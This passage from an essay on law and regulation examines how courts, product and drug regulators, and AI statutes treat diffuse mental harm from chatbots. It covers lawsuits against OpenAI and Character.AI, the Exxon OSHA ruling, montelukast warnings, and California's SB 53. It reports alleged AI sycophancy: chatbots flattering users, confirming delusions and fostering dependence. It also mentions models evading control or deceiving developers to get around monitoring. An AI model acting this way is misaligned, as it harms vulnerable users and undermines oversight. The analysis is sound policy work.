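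Survivors make better plaintiffs in some ways, because they can explain what they believed and when, and why they trusted the chatbot. But OpenAI can also question them and examine their psychiatric histories. This will be a particular problem for the man with bipolar disorder described in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and led to a suicide attempt. A plaintiff who recovers will also usually have a smaller claim.

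If the bereaved families are the only plaintiffs who win, OpenAI will have a strong financial reason to prevent suicides and a much weaker one to prevent delusions. A verdict for someone like Brooks would give it a stronger financial reason to prevent delusions too.

Suits over ordinary medical advice are a useful comparison because they involve the same product and the harm again comes through words. One couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that bad advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

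Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT's advice about treating his mental health struggles broke California law and led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. If a rule against unlicensed medical advice applies to chatbots, it should apply whether the patient has epilepsy or depression. A court that applied the rule to only the epilepsy case would be directly discounting mental harm. Courts could more easily justify different results on causation, because doctors understand why stopping an anti-seizure drug can kill someone much better than how a conversation might lead to psychosis.

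### When words cause the harm

The defendants in *Garcia* mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Character.AI compared the case to a 1980s lawsuit against Ozzy Osbourne by parents who said their son had killed himself after listening to the song "Suicide Solution", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

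American courts have long protected publishers and artists from claims that their work caused harm, including physical injury. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cites similar decisions about video games, including one in which a player had stabbed a boy. Free-speech law therefore applies to both physical and mental harm, but it affects mental harm more often because words can cause psychosis without anybody acting on them, which is rarely true of physical injury.

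The First Amendment can also limit what legislatures do. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so they deserve the same protection as books. California had relied on psychological studies linking such games to aggression, but the court said these showed correlation, not causation, and that a state restricting speech bears the risk of uncertain evidence. This is nearly the opposite of precaution, which allows restrictions before harm is proven. If chatbot replies receive the same protection, a law that restricts them because of their content will need much better evidence than regulators usually need to restrict a chemical or a toy.

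The plaintiffs reply that they are challenging a product's design, not the ideas it expresses. Conway could let the case continue without fully accepting this argument. She agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to games and social media but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to an AI.

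This ruling leaves the free-speech defence open. Calvert argues that chatbot output is protected speech. That protection would probably defeat most claims unless the plaintiff met the very strict test for incitement to violence. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Defendants can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement ended *Garcia* before an appeals court could review the question.

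The design argument works well for missing age checks, because a company can verify a user's age without changing what the chatbot writes. It is harder to apply to sycophancy, which consists entirely of words. But a court could condemn a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, whatever they believe, without condemning any particular opinion. The remedy is more difficult, because making a chatbot less agreeable changes what millions of people read, and the company could argue that a court should not order that.

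Companies can also use disclaimers as a defence. A radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT produced false information about him, and OpenAI won partly because it warns users that its output may be wrong, according to ABA Journal. Such a warning is less useful to someone experiencing psychosis, who may no longer be able to act on it.

### Why states are suing over deception

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states point, for example, to the company's age rating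 of 12 or 13 and over, and to its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

A state that sues a company for deception generally has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them, but it usually doesn't have to identify anyone who was injured. Suppose 100,000 parents in a state read a false assurance that a chatbot is safe for children, and the law allows a penalty of $1,000 per parent. The company could owe $100 million even if no child was harmed. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove more. Garcia's deception claim survived, but Florida law would have required her to prove that the deception caused actual damage.

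A state's deception claim is therefore well suited to diffuse harm. But to prove that calling a product "safe" was misleading, the state still has to show that the product carried a risk the company concealed or played down.

Bernard and Hendrix observe that the states' examples focus on physical harm and on harm that can lead to it. The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging violence, suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also mention financial losses and damage to critical thinking. The states bring up dependence mainly when they accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. They treat it more as a sign of the company's bad intentions than as an injury in its own right.

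Deception law doesn't require states to focus on deaths and delusions. A state could build a case on a false claim that a companion app reduces loneliness. The lawyers probably chose deaths and delusions because a single death makes a promise of safety look false, while a small rise in loneliness has to be explained with statistics. The choice may also reflect what attorneys general think voters care about. Even deception cases, the type of lawsuit best suited to diffuse harm, rely heavily on concentrated harm.

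Deception claims are also weak because a company can avoid future liability by changing its advertising and leaving the chatbot as it is. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, some parents would keep their children off it, but the children who still used it would be no safer. Some consumer-protection laws also forbid unfair practices, which can cover the product itself, but proving unfairness usually raises the question of injury again. Alaap Shah, a Washington lawyer, told ABA Journal in 2025 that he saw no regulatory framework for emotional or psychological harm from AI, but that broad consumer-protection powers were a partial substitute.

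### What social media cases show about diffuse harm

Lawsuits over social media are several years ahead of those over chatbots. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. The jury found that the companies had designed addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A New Mexico verdict the same month also found a social media company liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026).

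K.G.M. sued over harm to herself and won, although her case involved no death. The verdict shows that a jury can accept a product's design as a cause of psychological harm, even when the product mostly delivers words and images. But her harm was concentrated, so the verdict is weak evidence of how courts will treat diffuse harm.

Four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, came closer to testing how courts treat diffuse harm when they sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health. School districts generally bring such claims because they pay for extra counsellors and deal with disrupted classes when many pupils are slightly worse off. A California appeals court agreed with the trial court that the districts could not pursue negligence or nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

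The districts lost at least partly because they were suing over their own costs, and courts are traditionally wary of claims for money someone loses because another person was injured. An employer, for example, usually can't sue the driver who injured its best salesman. Still, diffuse harm is where institutions are most needed to sue on behalf of many people, since few individuals have enough at stake to sue on their own. When courts turn such institutions away, much of the harm goes uncompensated.

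State governments have done better. A group of them accused Meta of deliberately designing its products to be addictive. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge rejected most of Meta's attempt to end the case before trial and prepared it for an advisory jury in August 2026. Meta settled with state attorneys general that month. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the October suits against OpenAI, which repeat many of the same accusations. Meta would have had less reason to settle a weak case, though the settlement is not a finding that it harmed anyone.

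Individual plaintiffs still face intrusive arguments about what else might have caused their problems. Before the next round of California trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. This evidence is relevant if the violence could explain a teenager's depression. Anyone who sues over mental harm therefore has to expect questions about their family, which someone suing over a broken arm can usually avoid.

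### Allegations and findings

| Alleged harm | Cases | Outcome so far | What has been established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | *Garcia* | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, then settled | No finding on the cause of death |
| Suicide | *Raine* and similar ChatGPT cases | Coordinated before one judge | Allegations only |
| Delusions or psychosis without a death | Madden, Brooks, Irwin, Hill, Works | Three coordinated, two expected to join | Allegations only |
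| Bodily harm after medical advice | The epilepsy and embolism suits | Filed in 2026 | Allegations only |
| Mental harm to one young user | *K.G.M.* | Verdict against Meta and YouTube | A jury found negligence |
| Deception of the public | Nine states against OpenAI | Filed in 2026 | Allegations only |
| Harm to young people in many states | States against Meta | Settled in August 2026 | No finding from the settlement |
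| Harm to pupils, with costs to schools | Four school districts | Negligence and nuisance claims rejected on appeal | No finding that the harm did or didn't occur |

The number of suits in each row is a poor guide to how much of each harm chatbots cause. Plaintiffs' lawyers in injury cases usually work for a share of the award, so they look for large claims. In the coordinated cases, they expect to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses to prepare the first eight suits. A lawyer wouldn't spend that much to recover $2,000 for someone like Dan, who dropped his friends but never became ill. A class action could combine thousands of small claims, but the court would first have to find that common questions outweigh individual ones, and the reasons people stop seeing friends vary widely from person to person.

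### What changed without a verdict

Courts can also order precautions before they decide a case. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. She told the court that she was in immediate danger. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Emergency orders suit urgent risks involving a known person, so a user who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot could hardly obtain one.

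Character.AI changed its product while the lawsuits against it were still pending. It introduced a separate model for users under 18 and began notifying users after an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and added an age verification system. The lawsuits were probably one reason, but the Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating how chatbots affect children.

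The ban covers far more children than the few whose families sued. A 15-year-old who was only neglecting her friends had no realistic legal claim, but she also lost access to the feature that allegedly harmed Sewell. A lawsuit over a concentrated harm can therefore reduce a diffuse one when both come from the same design. Whether the ban helps her also depends on how the company carries it out. Lawyers for the families told Fortune that they worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off children who had already become dependent.

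## How product and workplace safety rules have treated mental harm

Regulation should suit diffuse harm better than tort law does, because a safety regulator doesn't have to identify the people a product hurt. But a regulator can act only on the harms its statute covers, and Congress wrote the main American safety statutes around 1970, with machines, chemicals and household goods in mind.

### What American safety laws count

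The U.S. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act partly to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". The U.S. Code (*15 USC 2052*) defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". Because the definition includes "frequent" illness, it can cover some diffuse harms, such as a mild illness that many people get. It doesn't explicitly include or exclude mental illness. A regulator could plausibly apply it to a product that made many people depressed, but loneliness, dependence and lost skills would be harder to cover because they aren't illnesses.

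Whether "illness" includes mental illness is disputed. In July 2026, a federal court considered the same word in a workplace safety case.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) require employers to record "work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses". According to Strom's *Does Mental Illness Count as Illness?*, OSHA at first treated mental illness like any other. Because it is often harder to tell whether work caused a mental illness, OSHA began in January 2001 to count one as work-related only if the employee chose to give the employer a suitably trained professional's opinion that it was. Work didn't have to be the only cause. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes depression or anxiety as recordable when stress at work contributed to it and the case met the general recording criteria.

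The condition lets employees keep a diagnosis private, but it also makes the records incomplete. Suppose 1,000 workers become mentally ill because of their jobs, half of them get a diagnosis, and a fifth of those tell their employer. The employers' logs would show 100 cases.

A worker could meet all of the rule's requirements and still have his illness left out of the count. In December 2021 a pipe burst at ExxonMobil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, and started a fire that burned for eight hours. A technician who was not on the emergency team went into the burning unit twice to show firefighters which valves to close. Two clinical social workers and his doctor later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Exxon decided that none of the three had the right training. The technician then found a fourth clinician through Exxon's assistance programme, and she made the same diagnosis and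 advised six more months off work. Exxon accepted her qualifications but wanted another opinion. When he refused to see anyone else, the company sent his file to a reviewer, who concluded that he did not have work-related PTSD.

OSHA cited Exxon for leaving the case out of its log, and an administrative judge set a penalty of $691. Three Fifth Circuit judges struck down both the penalty and the rule in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2026), holding that "illnesses" in the 1970 statute means only physical illnesses.

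The judges relied mainly on an exception in the statute, under which employers need not record minor injuries that require only first aid and don't involve medical treatment, loss of consciousness, restricted work or motion, or transfer to another job. They thought this list described physical harm and that "illnesses" should be read the same way. They also cited four dictionaries from the period whose definitions of illness did not expressly mention the mind. OSHA had found one that defined illness as an "unhealthy condition of body or mind", but the judges gave it little weight because critics considered that dictionary careless. They accepted that OSHA's reading might be plausible, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision required them to find the best reading themselves.

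The statutory list fits mental illness better than the court acknowledged. The judges wrote that mental conditions do not involve restriction of work, but a clinician had told this technician to stay off work for six months. Strom, a lawyer for a performers' union, adds that none of the four dictionaries excluded mental illness. He also thinks Congress must have expected knowledge of work-related illness to grow, as knowledge of lung disease among coal miners had.

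Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) explains that the court's reading of "illnesses" binds only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but that striking down the rule affects the whole country. In September the Secretary of Labor asked the court to leave the rule standing, but did not ask it to reconsider that reading. About half the states run their own workplace safety plans. Most of those have a matching rule that the decision does not automatically repeal, according to Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down OSHA's Workplace Mental Illness Recordkeeping Rule*.

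The records by themselves did not oblige employers to make work less harmful. OSHA has no specific standard for psychological safety. It relies on a general duty that, according to the National Law Review, covers hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". The rule was therefore a form of monitoring, but without such records it is hard to show that a stronger duty is needed.

### Europe's broader definition

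European Union product law covers mental health more clearly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which has applied since December 2024, companies may sell consumers only safe products. A safe product presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of health and safety protection. The recitals quote the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Under the recitals, manufacturers should also consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. Anyone applying the regulation must take the precautionary principle into account.

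The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list chatbots among the products covered. The Commission tells manufacturers that a product's design and foreseeable use should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep, or create risks for "consumers' cognitive abilities". That phrase could extend product safety to some epistemic harms, such as the loss of a skill.

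The guidelines are not binding, though, and the regulation excludes services. A company could argue that its chatbot is a service, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*. The argument looks weak in Europe because the regulation covers products that companies supply as part of a service.

National authorities must then rate the risk step by step, much as under the British guide. Under the European Union's criteria, they multiply the probabilities of the steps and combine the result with a severity level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is a minor harm treatable with first aid. Level 2 may need a hospital visit and affects functioning for up to six months. Level 3 normally means hospital treatment and either more than six months of impaired functioning or a permanent loss. Level 4 includes death.

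The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users. Each probability is the chance that the chatbot causes a given user that harm.

| Harm | Severity | Probability per user | People harmed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 4 | 1 in 2 million | 50 | Low |
| Psychosis with a hospital stay and eight months of impaired functioning | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 | High |
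| Three months of depression | 2 | 1 in 50 | 2 million | Serious |
| Mild withdrawal from friends | 1 | 1 in 3 | 33 million | Medium |

The depression gets the highest rating. If 5% of users would have become depressed anyway, the chatbot raises the rate to 7%, a relative risk of 1.4. A user who sued in Texas with only that statistic as evidence would lose, but a European authority could treat the same chatbot as a serious risk.

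Fifty deaths count as a low risk because the rating depends on each user's probability of harm, not on the number of users. A physical product that killed 50 people out of 100 million would get the same rating. Authorities can instead presume a serious risk if a product probably causes severe or life-threatening harm and users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. Someone who is losing touch with reality would fit the second condition well.

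Under the criteria, a small harm such as mild withdrawal can never reach the top rating, however many people it affects. The criteria also fit bodily injury better than psychological harm. One factor in severity is "what body part is injured", and a depression that lasts a year but never requires a hospital stay fits neither level 2 nor level 3. Authorities can presume some features dangerous without an individual assessment because the evidence for those hazards is well documented. These features include small parts in toys, flammable costumes and faulty electrical components, but nothing psychological. An authority could therefore act against the toy bear at once, but would have to assess the chatbot from the beginning.

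### The reactor at Three Mile Island

A 1983 decision is less of a barrier to regulating psychological harm than some American lawyers and officials have thought. On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but many residents left their homes for several days. The other reactor was shut down for refuelling at the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept it closed while considering whether the owner could run it safely.

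People Against Nuclear Energy, a residents' group, objected to the restart. It argued that the accident had left people anxious and helpless, with physical symptoms such as skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and that reopening the other reactor would keep them from recovering. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. The group wanted the commission to include these psychological effects in its study, but the commission refused.

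An appeals court sided with the residents, reasoning that agencies must consider psychological effects because they must consider effects on health, which includes psychological health. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The justices agreed that health could include psychological health but found the argument incomplete, because the statute covers effects on the physical environment. A harm therefore counts only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change.

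The commission had studied the physical changes the restart would cause, including low-level radiation, warm water in the river and more fog. The residents' distress had a different cause. The restart would create a risk of an accident, and perceiving that risk would make people ill. The court wrote that a risk is by definition "unrealized in the physical world", and held that the risk made the causal chain from the restart to the illness too long.

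The court also objected on practical grounds that agencies would have to spend money on psychiatric expertise they didn't otherwise need, leaving less to protect the environment. They would also struggle to tell people made ill by the risk from people who were upset because they opposed the policy. The residents of almost any neighbourhood could make a similar claim about a new jail.

The court based its decision on how the harm came about, so the severity of the harm made no difference. It imagined strict new rules that forced hospitals to close and caused many deaths. An agency wouldn't have to study those deaths under this statute either, because they wouldn't be environmental effects.

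The court did not rule on psychological harm that would follow if an accident happened, which it called "an entirely different case". It warned against assuming that a causal link too weak for environmental review would also be too weak for a tort claim, or the reverse. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that psychological injuries count under the statute, and contrasted the residents' fear with distress from the direct sensory impact of a physical change. A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1983) stressed that the court had rejected the argument that health claims fall outside the statute. *Psychological harm after PANE* went further and argued that the opinion supports a general duty for agencies to consider psychological effects.

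The decision only weakly supports ignoring harm to chatbot users. Someone who becomes anxious after reading about AI is in roughly the same position as the residents, because the harm comes from perceiving a risk. But when a chatbot confirms a user's delusions, the product harms the user directly, not through fear of an accident. The worry that people will disguise political objections as illness also hardly applies to such a user.

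The court's point about expertise is more relevant. A product regulator staffed by engineers and chemists may be unable to judge whether a chatbot causes depression. This lack of expertise is a good reason not to demand such judgements from an agency whose main job is something else, but it doesn't justify leaving the harm unexamined, because an agency has little reason to hire people who understand psychological harm until it is responsible for it.

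### How montelukast got its warning

Drug regulators have that expertise, and they act on psychiatric side effects, though not always quickly. In February 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved montelukast, an asthma and allergy pill that Merck sold as Singulair. The original label described the drug's distribution in the brain as "minimal" and did not mention psychiatric side effects (Taipei Times, 2023).

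Patients and parents then reported nightmares, aggression, hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. The FDA issued four safety communications in 2008 and 2009, and the drug's prescribing information came to include psychiatric warnings. In March 2020 the FDA (2020) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. That was 22 years after it approved the drug and 12 years after its first safety communication.

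Scientific American's *Asthma Drug Still Being Prescribed to Kids Despite Potential Mental Health Risks* gives reasons why the original trials could have missed these effects. Psychiatric symptoms tend to develop slowly and can vary from day to day, and the early safety tests focused on acute physical effects because the manufacturer, Merck, assumed that little of the drug reached the brain. People suing Merck say it knew otherwise, citing a 1996 patent that mentioned a possible use in treating "cerebral spasm". Organon, the Merck spin-off that now sells Singulair, stands by the drug's safety when doctors prescribe it as approved.

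The evidence in 2020 was far from conclusive. The FDA had found 82 reports of suicide in people who had taken montelukast. Of these, 48 had too little information to judge whether the drug had played any part, often because they left out when symptoms began or whether the person already had a mental illness. Many of the remaining 34 people had other risk factors. Reports of psychiatric problems had also risen around the time of the FDA's first communications in 2008, so publicity may have caused part of the increase.

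The FDA also ran a study in Sentinel, its system for analysing health insurance claims and other records. It compared montelukast with inhaled steroids, another asthma treatment, in 457,377 patients aged six and over. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups, was 1.06 for hospital treatment of depression (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.24) and 0.92 for self-harm (0.69 to 1.21). Neither result shows a clear difference. Montelukast users were 9% less likely to receive outpatient treatment for depression. Two people in each group died by suicide.

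These results don't show that montelukast is harmless. Sentinel could detect only problems that led to medical treatment and a bill, so it missed any child who had nightmares and stopped taking the pills. Most of the patients also took the drug after the 2008 communication, so the warnings may have led some to stop at the first symptoms, which would have made the drug look safer.

The FDA required the boxed warning anyway, which was a precaution in the strict sense. Many doctors and patients still didn't know about the risk, and people with hay fever had plenty of other treatments. The agency therefore advised doctors to prescribe montelukast for hay fever only when other medicines had failed or the patient couldn't tolerate them. For asthma, where an effective drug matters more, it asked doctors to weigh the risks and benefits for each patient.

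Later evidence has not settled the question. In a 2022 study of health records, patients on montelukast had about 14% higher odds of an insomnia diagnosis within a year, and 16 to 17% higher odds of an antidepressant prescription, according to Scientific American. FDA researchers later found that the drug binds to several receptors in the brain, according to CTV News. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* describes the published evidence as mixed. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* found 214 reports of suicide in the World Health Organization's database, but such reports can't establish how often the drug caused a death.

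If the 2022 figures reflect a real effect, montelukast causes a diffuse harm. About 9.3 million Americans received the drug in 2018. If 5% of them would have started an antidepressant anyway, a 16% increase would mean about 74,000 more people starting one, but the drug would account for only about one in seven new antidepressant prescriptions among its users. None of the users could meet the doubling rule, but a regulator can still restrict the drug.

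### Acting too late and acting on a false alarm

The FDA had to decide whether to require a boxed warning for montelukast without knowing whether the drug causes serious psychiatric reactions. Nobody knows yet, so it is still unclear whether the warning came too late or was a false alarm.

A warning that is too weak can hurt patients, and so can an unnecessary one. Suppose montelukast causes one serious reaction a year for every 10,000 users. At the 2018 level of use, that would be 930 cases a year, or about 11,000 between the first communication and the boxed warning. A stronger warning in 2008 would have prevented some of them. Now suppose the drug is harmless, but one in every 100 asthma patients gives it up because of the warning, and a tenth of those have a serious asthma attack as a result. The warning would then cause 1,000 attacks per million patients.

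A regulator can compare the two mistakes with a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the product causes the harm, *H* the harm that a precaution would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution if it doesn't. Waiting has an expected cost of *pH*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

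*C* is small for hay fever because patients can easily switch to another drug. If *H* is 9 and *C* is 1, the regulator should act once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. Losing the drug can be dangerous for asthma patients, so *C* is larger. If it is 6, the threshold rises to 40%. A regulator who thought the probability was 25% would therefore restrict the drug for hay fever but not for asthma, which is close to what the FDA did. The rule is simplified because it ignores any downside of the precaution when the harm is real.

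For chatbots, how much evidence a company needs before acting depends on the precaution. Users lose little when a chatbot is made less warm, as Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests, so a company could justify that change on fairly weak evidence of harm. Cutting lonely users off from a companion they rely on could hurt them badly if the chatbot was doing them good, so it needs stronger evidence. In both cases, a company that waits for proof is acting as if responding late does no harm.

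Severe psychiatric harm raises *H*, and good alternatives lower *C*. The rule applies equally to mental and physical harm. Regulators may respond more slowly to mental harm because they estimate *p* from weaker data, which is a reason to collect better data.

### What drug regulators have and chatbot regulators lack

The FDA could act on montelukast because it already had a system for finding side effects. A company has to test a drug in trials before selling it. Montelukast's trials missed its possible psychiatric effects but established that the drug worked, so the FDA could weigh a known benefit against an uncertain risk. Once a drug is approved, American law requires its manufacturer to pass on reports of serious side effects, and patients and doctors can report to the agency directly. The FDA can also order a company to study a drug already on sale, and it can search health records itself.

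General-purpose chatbots reach the public without comparable trials. Europe's product regulation excludes medicines because they go through a separate assessment of risks and benefits before sale, while the manufacturer of an ordinary consumer product analyzes the risks itself. The manufacturer must document the analysis and take corrective action, such as a recall, if it has reason to believe the product is dangerous. It must also report accidents that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, including illness. A psychotic episode could qualify, but a gradual loss of friends is hard to report as an accident.

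In some ways, a chatbot company could study its product's side effects better than the FDA can study a drug's. More than half of the montelukast suicide reports lacked basic facts such as when symptoms began. A chat log may contain those facts, along with everything the chatbot said. But *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a report on a Stanford HAI workshop, notes that no meaningful structures exist for sharing this data with regulators or independent researchers. Policymakers therefore can't tell how often sycophancy occurs, whom it affects or what it does to them.

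Chatbots also change much faster than drugs. Montelukast tablets had the same active ingredient in 2020 as in 1998, so 22 years of evidence applied to the same drug. According to Stanford HAI, companies update their models so often that safety findings quickly become outdated. If a regulator took 12 years to move from a first alert to a strong warning about a chatbot, the model that prompted the alert would be long out of use.

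Whether the FDA's rules apply to a mental-health app depends largely on what its maker claims. According to Stanford HAI, apps such as Wysa that promote emotional well-being without making medical claims fall outside the rules for medical devices. The workshop's participants found no broad agreement on where a wellness feature ends and a clinical function begins. They also did not think existing rules or third-party testing were adequate for AI tools that people use for therapy and emotional support. Federal bills were still pending in July 2026 and mostly concerned minors, while states had introduced more than 140 bills on AI in mental health.

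Under this approach, a company can avoid the device rules by claiming less for its chatbot, even if the chatbot affects users in the same way. Merck had no such option with montelukast, because the medical claim that it treated asthma let the FDA act on every side effect, including psychiatric ones. The FDA has no similar reason to examine a companion app's effects on users if its maker claims only that the app is good company.

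## Which harms trigger duties under AI laws

A law written for AI could cover a chatbot's psychological effects regardless of what the chatbot's maker claims about it. American lawmakers have passed two main kinds of AI safety law. One applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and is meant to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack. The other applies to companion chatbots and is mostly meant to prevent suicide and self-harm. The European Union's AI Act overlaps with both. A user who slowly becomes depressed or dependent gets almost no protection from the American laws and uncertain protection from the European one.

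### How California defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

Nearly everything in the law depends on how it defines that term. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

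- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't define "serious injury," so the phrase might include psychosis. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily injure more than 50 of them. The "single incident" requirement is a bigger obstacle. If 10,000 people become depressed over a year, each after their own conversations, their cases are hard to describe as one incident, though a lawyer could argue that the release of a faulty update was one.

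SB 53's list of behaviours excludes this harm however many people die. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusions isn't helping to build a weapon, committing a listed crime or escaping anyone's control. If a faulty update led 60 users to kill themselves on the same night, there would be more than 50 deaths, arguably in a single incident. The risk would still not be catastrophic under SB 53, because encouraging suicide is a crime in California but isn't on the list.

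SB 53's definition also excludes some bodily harm. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a common medicine and 60 patients died, the law would not cover those deaths. The definition covers only a few ways a disaster can happen, which don't include conversations with willing users. So it doesn't give harm less weight just because it is mental.

California's incident-reporting rules are stricter about bodily harm. A company must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or a loss of control over the model, when this causes "death or bodily injury". Even if nobody is hurt, it must report within 15 days that a model deceived it to get around its monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires companies to report this early warning sign of a catastrophe, but not a finding that their chatbot is making users ill.

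The gap may last because California doesn't require its Department of Technology to review the definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers.

### New York and Illinois

New York originally passed a stronger law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a heavily amended version in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), explains that the original prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or autonomous conduct by the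 model. The prohibition could block a model's release, but it didn't cover slow psychological harm.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such prohibition. Its definition of catastrophic risk now matches California's, so it excludes the same harms. The Act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

One rule in the amended Act can still keep a model out of New York. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the developer can comply with this rule without testing its models.

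Starting in 2028, New York's regulator must issue annual reports that include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the Act that it recommends. It could use these reports to publish evidence about depression or dependence, but the Act does not require companies to send it any.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks each year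 whether the company has complied with its catastrophic-risk duties, so a company could pass the audit even if its chatbot were making thousands of users ill.

None of the three laws sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. SB 53 comes closest by requiring a company to follow its own framework, which must describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the framework promises not to release a model above some level of risk, the company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. But the company decides what to promise, and the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk.

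### Manipulation bans in the EU AI Act

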